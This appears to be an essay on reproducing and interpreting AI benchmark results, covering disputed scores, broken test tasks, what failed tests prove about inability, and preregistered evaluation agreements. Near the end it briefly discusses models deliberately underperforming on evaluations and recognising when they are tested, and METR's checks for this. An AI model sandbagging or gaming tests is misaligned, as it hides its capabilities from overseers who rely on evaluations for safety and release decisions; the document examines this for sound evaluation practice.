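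Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (November 2024) that the San Diego group hadn't run the method as described. Their main objection was that the group had left out pre-training. In the *Nature* paper, the system practised on other chip designs before adapting to the new one, and learning from that experience was the point of the method. They also objected that the group had used a twentieth as many processes to collect practice data and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early in some cases, and tested on older kinds of chips.

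If these objections are right, Cheng and colleagues tested a weaker procedure, and the result is a non-reproduction. But they had a reason for leaving out pre-training. According to the instructions with Google's code, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper, at least on the example design, and Google couldn't release the pre-trained model. Anyone who followed these instructions could fairly expect good results without pre-training. Google replied that the released code had always let users do their own pre-training.

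Two claims are in dispute. The *Nature* paper's claim concerns the pre-trained system on Google's own chips, and the San Diego experiments don't contradict it. The claim in the instructions was broader, because it implied that people could skip the pre-training. The experiments are strong evidence against a broad version of that claim, in which the method beats the alternatives on ordinary designs without pre-training. Leaving out pre-training excuses the poor results only if pre-training is essential, and in that case Google's instructions were misleading.

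*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023 while it looked into the criticism. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum in which the Google team stressed the role of pre-training. Google also renamed the method AlphaChip and released a model pre-trained on 20 blocks from its own chips. Google says it has used the method in several generations of those chips. This is evidence that the method is useful to Google, but not that it beats a good commercial tool, because outsiders can't see what other tools would have produced on the same designs.

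The release of the pre-trained model removed one obstacle to a decisive test, but the two sides would still have to agree on the chip designs, the computing budget, how much further training the model may have, and how long the competing methods may run. Until they do, non-reproduction remains the best label for the 2023 experiments. The original claim is also less certain than a claim published in *Nature* would normally be.

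### What settled the cases

| Case | First label | Label now | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Non-reproduction | Non-reproduction of the internal result | ARC Prize had tested both versions of the model |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath | Non-reproduction | Non-reproduction | Records of OpenAI's run showed much longer reasoning |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None, as nobody had tested the released model | Contradiction for the released model | LMArena tested the released model |
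| GPT-6 Astra | Reproduced | Reproduced | ARC Prize ran both scaffolds and published the settings |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None for the private tests | None for the private tests | Nothing yet |
| Reflection 70B | Undefined outcome | Contradiction for two mathematics scores | The developer's side found a bug |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Contradiction | Contradiction | Outsiders found a flaw in the test |
| Google's chip placement | Non-reproduction | Non-reproduction | Nothing yet |

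Repeated attempts to get the same score settled none of these disputes. Access to the exact model helped with Maverick, and a record of the original run helped with o3-mini. Errors were the most decisive evidence, because they explained the disputed scores as well as casting doubt on them. Sakana's critics could find an error within a day because they had the programs. Finding the one in Reflection's case took a month, until Chaudhary published the test code. The chip-placement dispute has lasted for years, and the original designs are still private.

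Access to a model wasn't always enough to check its reported score. ARC Prize could show that the two versions of o3 differed, but no outsider could run the older one on FrontierMath, so OpenAI's reported 25% will probably never be properly tested.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often developers' scores are wrong, because they became famous for a large gap, a well-known company or an embarrassing explanation. Epoch AI reproduced eight scores on GPQA Diamond to within 3 points, and those got little attention. Disputes are also more memorable when someone eventually finds the cause, so causes are probably found less often than the well-known cases suggest.

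Most problems with outside tests are more mundane. When Epoch AI ran the hardest part of FrontierMath on xAI's model Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI sent those problems straight to grading, where an affected problem usually scored zero, and Grok 4 scored 2% overall. If it had solved all eight, it would have scored 19%. The result could have been disputed like the others, but Epoch AI published the number of errors next to the score, so readers could see that the 2% was weak evidence of the model's ability.

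## When failure is read as proof of inability

Without the count of connection errors, many readers would have taken Grok 4's 2% score to mean that the model can't do research-level mathematics. People also draw this kind of conclusion from tests that run without technical errors, and a model's failure on a task is then reported in headlines as an inability to do it.

A handful of failed attempts at task 37 in one set-up doesn't prove that the model cannot solve it, because that claim covers every prompt, scaffold and budget, including those nobody has tried. The claim needs limits before anyone can test it. A testable version would be that the model solves task 37 less than once in a hundred attempts, using at most two million tokens per attempt, with any elicitation method the tester knows of.

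### Evidence for the stronger claim

Before claiming that a model lacks a capability, a tester should try hard to get it to succeed. If the model still fails with different prompts, a second scaffold and ten times the budget, fewer explanations other than inability remain. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that succeeds one time in ten will often fail ten times in a row.

Easier versions of the task help show whether a failure comes from the model or the set-up. Suppose the model always repairs a program with one faulty file, sometimes repairs one with four, and never repairs one with eight. The connection and the marking evidently work, and the failures begin as the task gets harder. If the model can't repair even a program with one faulty file, although much older models can, the tester should suspect the set-up.

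It also helps to know that a person or another model can solve task 37 in the tester's own set-up, because this shows that the task has a solution and that the marking program accepts it. A well-known paper from Apple went wrong on this point.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. They used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. Two of these caused most of the argument:

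- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The team analysed 25 answers per model at each size and let the Claude and DeepSeek models write up to 64,000 tokens. A program replayed the moves and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

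All the models did well on small versions of at least some of the puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size (around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi). Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack generalizable reasoning beyond certain levels of complexity and may be running into fundamental barriers. Newspapers including *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered the story.

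### Zeros that no answer could have avoided

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Apple used a three-person boat for every puzzle with more than three pairs, including those with six or more, but at most five pairs can cross with that boat. A model that correctly answered that such a puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

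Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, the list of moves for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens, which fits within the limit, but the list for 13 takes 82,000, which doesn't. Even 12 disks may not fit, because Apple's prompt told the models to write out complete lists of moves while reasoning, and a model that did so once and then repeated the list as its answer would need 82,000 tokens.

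However, the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,600 tokens. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would have used up the limit at seven or eight disks. Lawsen corrected the calculation after readers objected that models don't do this. The reply now suggests that the models chose to stop, and cites a rerun in which one wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

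Apple recorded all of these cases as failures, but they are very different as evidence:

| Puzzle | Why the answer got zero | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, six or more pairs, boat for three | No solution exists | Undefined |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more disks | The full list exceeds 64,000 tokens | Undefined |
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 disks | The list fits once but not twice | Depends on the individual answer |
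| Any solvable puzzle, where the model stops early by choice | The list is incomplete | Valid failure to follow the instructions, but weak evidence of inability |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 to 11 disks | Illegal move | Valid failure |
| River Crossing, three to five pairs | Illegal move | Valid failure |

In the first two rows the score was fixed before the model wrote a word, so it contains no information about the model.

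In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They explain that six pairs need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle and makes it less suitable for testing planning. With a smaller boat, the six-pair puzzle has no solution. They also argue that the correction leaves their main result intact, because the models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings to solve.

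### What the valid failures show

The revised version gives good evidence against the suggestion that models simply stopped early. With ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first illegal move usually came around move 100, and with eight disks around move 40 or 50. A model that had only stopped early would have left a list that was incomplete but correct up to that point.

An early mistake doesn't necessarily mean that the model has lost track of the problem. If each token is right with probability p, a list of T tokens is entirely right with probability p^T. A small chance of error at each token can therefore make the score collapse on long lists, even if the model is equally good at every move. Lawsen quotes this formula to criticise people who treat it as an unavoidable limit.

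Slips alone probably don't explain Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time. Suppose it succeeded 24 times out of 25. Five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255, so with the same rate of slips per move it should have solved 0.96^(255/31), or about 71%, of the eight-disk puzzles. It solved almost none. The model must have made more mistakes per move as the number of disks grew, and that part of Apple's interpretation is sound.

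Shojaee and colleagues also set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, but this did not prevent the collapse, which came slightly earlier in Tower of Hanoi, at eight disks instead of nine. Giving the models a procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi barely helped either. The researchers report the same for a checker-swapping puzzle, to show that the result isn't peculiar to Tower of Hanoi. But the checkers procedure tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following it still has to search for the solution, so its failure there is weaker evidence that it can't carry out known steps.

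Lawsen also asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always got this right in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen concluded that the models understand the puzzle and fail only at writing out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning.

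Both observations can be true. The programs contradict the claim that these models have no way to solve 15 disks but leave open whether a model can reliably carry out a few hundred moves without running a program. As in the dispute about letter analogies, the two sides disagree mostly about which of these abilities should be called "reasoning", and rerunning the test can't settle that.

### Later reruns

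Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, ran both disputed puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size. To keep output limits from affecting the Tower of Hanoi results, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

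*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with up to eight disks. No answer was cut off, and performance collapsed again. Each test was run only once, so the exact number of disks at which the collapse began is uncertain.

Both groups also tried set-ups that might have helped but lowered performance. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of the model take turns, the pair began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly. Su and colleagues let models make one move at a time through a software tool that showed the new position and blocked illegal moves. Success dropped at smaller sizes than before, again because the models kept returning to earlier positions. Su and colleagues tried this only with the versions that don't reason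 at length. These results add little to the case for inability, because a set-up that handicaps a model even on easy puzzles can't show the hardest puzzle it could solve.

On solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. A simple routine is enough to do this. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across after 197 crossings, with nobody ever separated from their own agent. The model had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty. Anyone who uses "easier versions" as evidence has to show that they are easier.

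The Spanish team also found that Gemini easily solved puzzles with two or three pairs and a two-person boat. Apple had used the same sizes, and the models it tested mostly failed at three pairs. The failures may be genuine for those models, but they don't support a conclusion about reasoning models in general.

The collapse in Tower of Hanoi is therefore the best supported of Apple's findings. It recurred in two other groups' tests, including one with a different model and one with no cut-off answers. The drop in effort has some support too, because Gemini wrote less per request once the puzzles became too hard, though the two copies working together did not. Neither rerun tested whether supplying the solution procedure helps. The results for six or more pairs no longer stand, and the claim of "fundamental barriers" has lost its support. That was the boldest claim, because it requires the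 failures to persist in set-ups and models that nobody had tested. All of these experiments used models from 2025, so later models need to be tested separately.

### Broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

Flawed programming tasks are harder to spot than a puzzle that mathematics can show has no solution. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

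An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected and ran each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks may be broken.

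Most of the flaws can make correct work fail. Some hidden tests require details that the instructions never mention, and some instructions mislead the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space where the hidden test expected two. A model that followed the instructions would fail, and a tester who counted that failure as inability would be wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit posted on the forum LessWrong, covered the whole set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

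Other tasks have the opposite fault, because their tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. OpenAI's agents found this in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers in 9.4%. Excluding those tasks leaves roughly 23 to 25% of the benchmark where good work may be rejected. If all of these were impossible, no model could score above about 77%, but the best score had already reached 80.3%, so models must have passed some of them. They may have guessed the missing requirement, or remembered or copied the original solution. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because of such copying.

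A success on a broken task is thus about as hard to interpret as a failure. If 27 of the 100 tasks in the developer's benchmark have such flaws, many of the 30 that its model failed may be among them. A tester could still reproduce the score of 70, but could not conclude from it that the model is unable to do 30% of such work.

### One success in ten

Even sound tasks can miss an ability that a model shows only occasionally. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026 by the British and American government institutes for AI testing, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. On average, it got only about halfway.

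If the institutes had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of missing Kimi K3's one success in ten. "Kimi K3 cannot complete the simulation" would then have looked like a reasonable summary. Reporting only the average would have given the same impression. Two stronger models had completed the simulation in six and seven attempts out of ten, so the institutes knew that it could be completed and that their set-up could record a success. Ten failures by Kimi K3 would therefore have been stronger evidence of inability, but still not conclusive.

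The single success is also limited evidence. UK AISI and CAISI note that the simulated network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended network.

### Two ways to be wrong

A company that takes a failed test as proof that a model lacks a dangerous capability may release the model without the safeguards it needs. OpenAI makes a similar point about flawed coding tests, whose results it uses in decisions about safety and release. A test that rejects correct work makes a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is.

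The opposite error is to reject every negative result because better elicitation might have succeeded. Testing then becomes pointless, and developers have to treat every model as dangerous from the start.

How strongly a failed test suggests inability depends on how often the test would reveal the capability in a model that has it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can do something dangerous. If the test would reveal the capability 90% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70), or about 4%. If the test would reveal it only 40% of the time, a failure lowers the probability to about 20%. Somebody who rejects all negative results stays at 30%, which in effect assumes that the test never reveals the capability.

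Whether 4% is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards to a harmless one, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A failure on the strong test could then justify omitting the safeguards, but a failure on the weak test couldn't. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to estimate, but the example shows why a failed test can be enough evidence for one decision and not for another.

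The consequences of reading failure as proof of inability depend on the capability. For an ordinary product, if only the developer's own engineers can get a score of 70 from the model, a customer who will get 60 can sensibly ignore the higher score. If the capability is dangerous, it may matter a great deal that one skilled team can elicit it, since that team might want to use it. The risk is greater with an open model, because strangers can keep improving the elicitation for years after the official test and the developer can't recall the copies.

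Companies already draw major conclusions from negative results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, calls the existing tests for these capabilities weak, partly because models probably recognize that they are being tested and testers may not have elicited their best performance.

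METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

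It was reasonable to accept the negative result in this case, because METR had to reach some judgement and weak evidence of limited capabilities is better than none. But a finding that the current model isn't capable enough has to be established again for the next model, whereas good safeguards might still work on a somewhat stronger one.

A model may also underperform on purpose. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR looked for signs of this in GPT-5 by having an AI system search the model's reasoning and by asking OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Such checks can't prove inability, but they remove one other explanation for a failure.

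More access can also change an assessment. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic supplied extensive private data about how much its models were speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

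## Agreeing on the procedure and reporting the outcome

Developers and testers usually argue about a test's assumptions after they have seen the score, when each side already knows which assumption would help it. Nosek and Errington's *The best time to argue about what a replication means?* (2020) argues for having this debate before the results are known. Its main example, from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, is an experiment testing whether a treatment lengthens the lives of mice with leukaemia. The experiment required transplanting leukaemia cells into mice with weakened immune systems, and the replication team proposed a different way of weakening the immune system. The team, the reviewers and the original researchers all thought this wouldn't affect the answer. When the treatment made no difference to survival, the reviewers said the change of technique was crucial.

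The reviewers may have been right, since the technique could matter for reasons nobody had considered. But all they had learned about it in the meantime was that the replication had failed. In another case, a reviewer for a psychology journal objected to the setting of a replication, so the journal commissioned a second one in a setting that met the reviewer's criteria. The finding mostly held up in the first setting and failed in the second. The reviewer then called the second study obviously flawed.

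Nosek and Errington propose what they call precommitment, in which the original researchers and the replicators design a test together, agree that it will be meaningful whatever the result, and record the plan before anyone runs it. They compare this to a bet. Someone who will bet on a finding only under much narrower conditions than the original paper stated believes a narrower claim. By the same logic, a developer who would bet that its model solves 70 of 100 tasks only in the developer's own scaffold, with ten million tokens per task, should have stated those conditions when it announced the score.

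The leukaemia case also shows that prior agreement doesn't always prevent disputes, since everyone had accepted the technique beforehand. Anyone who changes their mind after signing a plan has put forward a new hypothesis, which needs its own experiment. Nosek and Errington saw this happen in a trial of prior agreement, in which original researchers and other experts reviewed the plans for replications before anyone ran them. One of the 15 resulting papers still set off a bitter public quarrel. Another failed to confirm that superstitions improve performance, and the replicators presented the possible reasons as questions for later studies. The trial shows that prior agreement is workable, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many disputes prior agreement prevents.

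### What to fix before the test

For the developer's claim of 70, an agreement could fit on one page:

| What to fix | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Model version | The March release, extended reasoning on, through the developer's own service |
| Tasks | The 100 tasks of the second edition, listed one by one |
| Scaffold | The developer's, in a named version that the tester installs |
| Budget | Two million tokens and ten hours per task |
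| Number of runs | One per task |
| Tolerance | 5 points |
| Check that the set-up works | An older model, whose score of 45 nobody disputes, gets at least 35, and the marking program accepts 20 of the developer's saved solutions |
| Undefined runs | Retry up to three times if the connection or the tester's equipment fails; count it as a failure if the model exceeds its budget; report anything left over separately |

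Each side should also write down the score it expects. Nosek and Errington think a replication is most informative when both sides endorse the design but predict different results. If the developer predicts 70 and the tester 60, neither can later claim to have expected a different score.

It helps to list the tasks individually, because a rule for selecting them isn't always enough to reproduce the same set. Batzner and colleagues reran a public evaluation and got entirely different examples from the official run. They traced the difference to the data-processing software, which had changed the order of the rows. They marked the comparison "N/A" because reporting zero agreement would have looked like a failure of the models or the earlier evaluators.

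The check on the set-up has to use something other than the disputed score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to make sure their early results are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. This is sensible when the published score is used only to detect a faulty server. But if the score is disputed, this advice leads back to Collins's circle, because the tester would keep adjusting the set-up until the model scored about 70.

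The Network also suggests doing this check on an exploratory set, which may contain only two to five tasks. That is enough to notice when nothing works. But if a fault cuts the model's true success rate from 70% to 50%, the model will still solve three or more of five tasks half the time.

A tester who wants to improve prompts or settings needs to do so on tasks that don't count toward the reported score. As a rule of thumb, the Network recommends using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% for the reported score. With only 100 tasks, this would leave about 25 for the score, and the 95% interval around a score of 70% would extend 18 points in each direction. If the dispute is over these particular tasks, the tester would do better to tune on other tasks of the same kind.

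### One result, three scores

Suppose the developer and the tester agreed on every row of the table except the last. The tester makes 100 runs, one per task. The model succeeds in 58 and fails in 30, and the other 12 are undefined because the connection dropped. The score depends on how the tester treats those 12 runs.

| Treatment of undefined runs | Score | Within 5 points of 70? | Verdict with 1,000 tasks, allowing for chance |
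|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 58 of 100, or 58% | No | Contradiction |
| Leave them out | 58 of 88, or 66% | Yes | Undecided |
| Assume that all would have succeeded | 70 of 100, or 70% | Yes | Agreement |

If the agreement accepts any score within 5 points of 70 but doesn't say how to score the 12 runs, whether the claim passes depends on a choice made after the results are known. The developer will want to leave the runs out, and the tester may want to count them as failures. Both treatments are common, so either side can cite existing practice.

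A rule that allows for chance, like the one based on confidence intervals, is more cautious. With 100 tasks, the interval for the gap runs from −1 to 25 points if the tester counts the 12 undefined runs as failures, from −9 to 17 if the tester leaves them out, and from −13 to 13 if the tester counts them all as successes. With a tolerance of 5 points, all three results are undecided, so the treatment of the 12 runs doesn't change the verdict.

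This protection disappears in a larger test. The last column shows the three intervals if both sides had run 1,000 tasks with the same proportions of successes, failures and undefined runs. They are 8 to 16 points, about 0 to 8, and −4 to 4, so the same records could support any of the three verdicts.

If the tester leaves out the undefined runs, comparing the result with the developer's 70% is also misleading, because the tester's 66% covers 88 tasks and the developer's 70% covers 100. If the model solved 9 of the 12 omitted tasks in the developer's test, it solved 61 of the other 88, or 69%, and the gap on the shared tasks is about 3 points. If it solved only 3 of the 12, it solved 67 of the other 88, or 76%, and the gap is about 10 points. A tester who leaves tasks out should leave them out of both scores, which is possible only if the developer publishes its results task by task.

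Some conclusions don't need any assumption about the undefined runs. If the model had succeeded in 40 of 100 runs with 12 undefined, its score would be between 40 and 52, which is more than 5 points below the reported 70 in every case. Scores from 65 to 75 count as agreement, but 12 undefined runs leave a 12-point range of possible scores, which can't fit within those 10 points. Agreement therefore can't be established without an assumption about the undefined runs. The two sides could agree in advance to give no overall verdict if, for example, more than 5 runs in 100 are still undefined after retries.

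The tester should repeat a run that stopped because the connection dropped, as Epoch AI does, but count a run as a failure if it stopped because the model used up its agreed tokens or memory.

The decision to retry must also depend on the log, not the score. Suppose the tester suspects hidden faults, reruns all 30 failures and gets 7 successes. The total rises from 58 to 65, which is within the tolerance. But the tester never reran the 58 successes, some of which might have failed the second time.

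### Wording the outcome

The Network describes preregistration as best practice, and says it includes drafting the results report before the evaluators start setting up the model. A tester can therefore write a sentence for each possible outcome in advance and fill in the numbers later. Careful wording matters because many readers won't look at the records. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) lists credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance among the growing uses of evaluation results.

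For a contradiction, using the larger test and a prior agreement to count undefined runs as failures, the report could read:

> The March release solved 580 of 1,000 tasks under the procedure agreed with the developer, who had reported 700. The 120 runs without an answer count as failures, as agreed in advance. The 95% interval for the gap is 8 to 16 points, above the agreed tolerance of 5 points. This result contradicts the claimed score under the stated conditions.

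For a non-reproduction, using the smaller test and the same agreement:

> The March release solved 58 of 100 tasks under the agreed procedure. The 12 runs that gave no answer were counted as failures. The developer had reported 70. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1 to 25 points, so this test did not reproduce the claimed score but does not rule it out.

For an undefined outcome, where nobody had agreed on a rule:

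> The March release solved 58 tasks and failed 30. Another 12 runs ended without an answer because the connection dropped, and the agreed procedure has no rule for scoring them. The score is between 58% and 70%, depending on the rule. This test neither confirms nor contradicts the claim.

All three statements give the counts before the verdict, so readers who disagree with the rule can apply their own. They avoid the phrase "failed to replicate" because it could describe any of the three outcomes. They also avoid the word "cannot" because it would turn a result about one procedure into a claim about every procedure.

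### What to test next

After an unclear result, the tester should start with checks that are cheap and could invalidate the test, and only later pay for more precision. For the 58, 30 and 12, a sensible order would be:

1. Rerun the 12 undefined runs. Seven successes would bring the total to 65. If these tasks are no harder than the other 88, the model will get at least seven about 80% of the time.
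2. Look through the 30 failures for cut-off answers and missing files, and run the developer's saved solutions through the marking program on those tasks.
3. Repair any fault that turns up, then rerun all 100 tasks and the older model. If the older model's score also jumps well above its accepted value, the repair has probably made the test too easy.
4. Run the developer's scaffold and a standard one several times each, to find out whether the scaffold explains the gap.
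5. Have both sides run more tasks, or the same tasks repeatedly, until the interval is narrow enough for the agreed tolerance.
6. Try better prompts or a larger budget.

The last step tests a different claim, because it departs from the agreed conditions. The two sides should also agree in advance how many of these steps to take. Otherwise the tester, or a developer who is paying for the test, can stop as soon as the score looks right.

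### What existing guidance covers

Medical researchers have long had to deal with tests that give no usable answer, such as an unreadable scan. Under the 2015 version of STARD, a reporting standard for studies of how accurately a medical test detects a disease, researchers report how they handled indeterminate results and, separately, missing data. Its template flow diagram has boxes for inconclusive results, so readers can see how many patients were left out of the calculation and at what stage. AI testers could copy that diagram almost unchanged, with 100 runs at the top and 58, 30 and 12 at the bottom. But STARD doesn't prescribe how to count inconclusive results. Researchers can leave them out as long as they disclose it, though this may make a test look more accurate than it would be in a clinic.

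The Network's guidance comes closest to covering undefined runs in AI. It recommends that evaluators document each fault, decide whether to rerun the affected part, and record what they changed. It also recommends keeping the full logs, the model version, the provider and all the settings. But it has no rule for scoring a run that still has no result, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves tests of AI agents mostly to other documents, although many of its practices apply to those tests. Dropped connections and exhausted budgets are most damaging in long agent runs.

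NIST published its draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft does cover agent systems. Its three sections deal with choosing benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the funding pitch *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, the draft compares writing down criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. None of the three sections is devoted to what happens when two evaluators disagree, and the practices are voluntary. In November 2026 NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI helps people with a task. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.)

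*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for how developers describe evaluations in their model reports, starting with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For some criteria, it accepts a general statement about a group of tests. This saves repetition, but a developer could truthfully describe the group's usual procedure without mentioning that 12 runs of one test had crashed. The standard applies to the developer's report, so it can't by itself settle what an outside tester's different result means.

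The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in one respect, because companies that sign it commit to following it. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (the result carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain the result again). These are the right goals for the 70, but the code does not set a tolerance, a rule for undefined runs or a procedure for conflicting scores, so a developer and a tester could accept all three goals and still disagree about the 12 dropped connections.

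*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most detailed protocol for planning a test. Evaluators set their goals, design the test, write a project plan and preregister it. They may change the plan later, but have to record and justify each change. Carro and colleagues suggest that the protocol could sometimes serve as the requirements for an evaluation contract. This would suit both developer and evaluator, because otherwise the evaluator alone sets the plan, and a developer who has never seen it can still object to any part of it.

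A preregistered plan can include a rule for missing data. In their audit of academic papers, Gringras and Salahshoor fixed in advance how they would fill in missing values for one of their main measures, and later listed where they had departed from the plan.

### How much evaluators report now

Few published scores come with enough information to support any of this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, combined public results from 30 organisations into one database. They checked whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with a minimum set of settings. For simple tests the minimum is the temperature and the limit on output tokens. For tests of agents it also includes the scaffold, the plan and the limits of the evaluation. Of 50,461 combinations, 48,698 lacked at least one of these, or 96.5%. (This is a share of the combinations, not of the database's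 101,955 individual results.)

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published the settings in a document missing from the database, but a tester who starts from the database would still have to look for them.

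The database also has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks. Some plans may exist without being linked. The minimum settings that Reuel and colleagues checked also leave out the number of undefined runs and how the evaluator scored them, so a result could pass their reproducibility check and still be either 58% or 66%.

### Publishing every verdict

Outside checks are rare, or at least rarely published. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. This doesn't show that half of all published scores are wrong, because the 5% threshold makes no allowance for chance, and testers may be more likely to publish a score that differs from the developer's than one that matches it.

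Selective publication can create a dispute even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a model's true success rate is 70% and 20 testers each try it on their own 100 tasks. Their lowest score will typically be about 61% and their highest about 79%. If only the tester who got 61% publishes, because the others think a matching result isn't worth reporting, the developer appears to have exaggerated. If the developer commissioned all 20 tests and publishes only the best, the model appears stronger than it is.

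Publishing every verdict, including "undefined", would largely solve this problem. Readers could combine the 20 scores and see that they centre on 70. They could also check how often each tester's set-up produces undefined runs, which would help them judge how far to trust the next failure from that set-up. Carro and colleagues note that most jurisdictions already require researchers to register clinical trials and their analysis plans in advance, which makes it easier to notice when results never appear. An AI register would need only the agreed page, a date and eventually an outcome.

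Another proposal is to report two scores for each model, one with a standard scaffold and one with a scaffold the developer chooses. ARC Prize already does this for ARC-AGI-3. If the tester gets 60 with the standard scaffold and 70 with the developer's, the developer's claim stands and customers know that it depends on the developer's scaffold. If the tester gets 60 with both, the developer can no longer blame the standard scaffold for the lower score.

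Reporting two scores also lets companies advertise the higher one. Each score therefore has to appear with its label, and tables that compare models should use scores from the same column. The developer's scaffold also needs limits, such as François Chollet's rule that its settings be general and available to every customer.

### Cost, secrecy, delay and influence

The full procedure is expensive. ARC Prize's best runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $45,000 for the two scaffolds together, and repeated runs would multiply that. The Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and leaves open which practices they should prioritize. But much of the procedure costs little. Filling in the one-page agreement and deciding how to treat dropped connections takes a few hours, and may save a second round of expensive runs. When money is short, the tester should keep the agreement,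 the check on the set-up and the published counts, and drop the second scaffold or the extra runs. The tester can then honestly report the outcome as "undecided". The full procedure is worth paying for when someone is about to act on the result.

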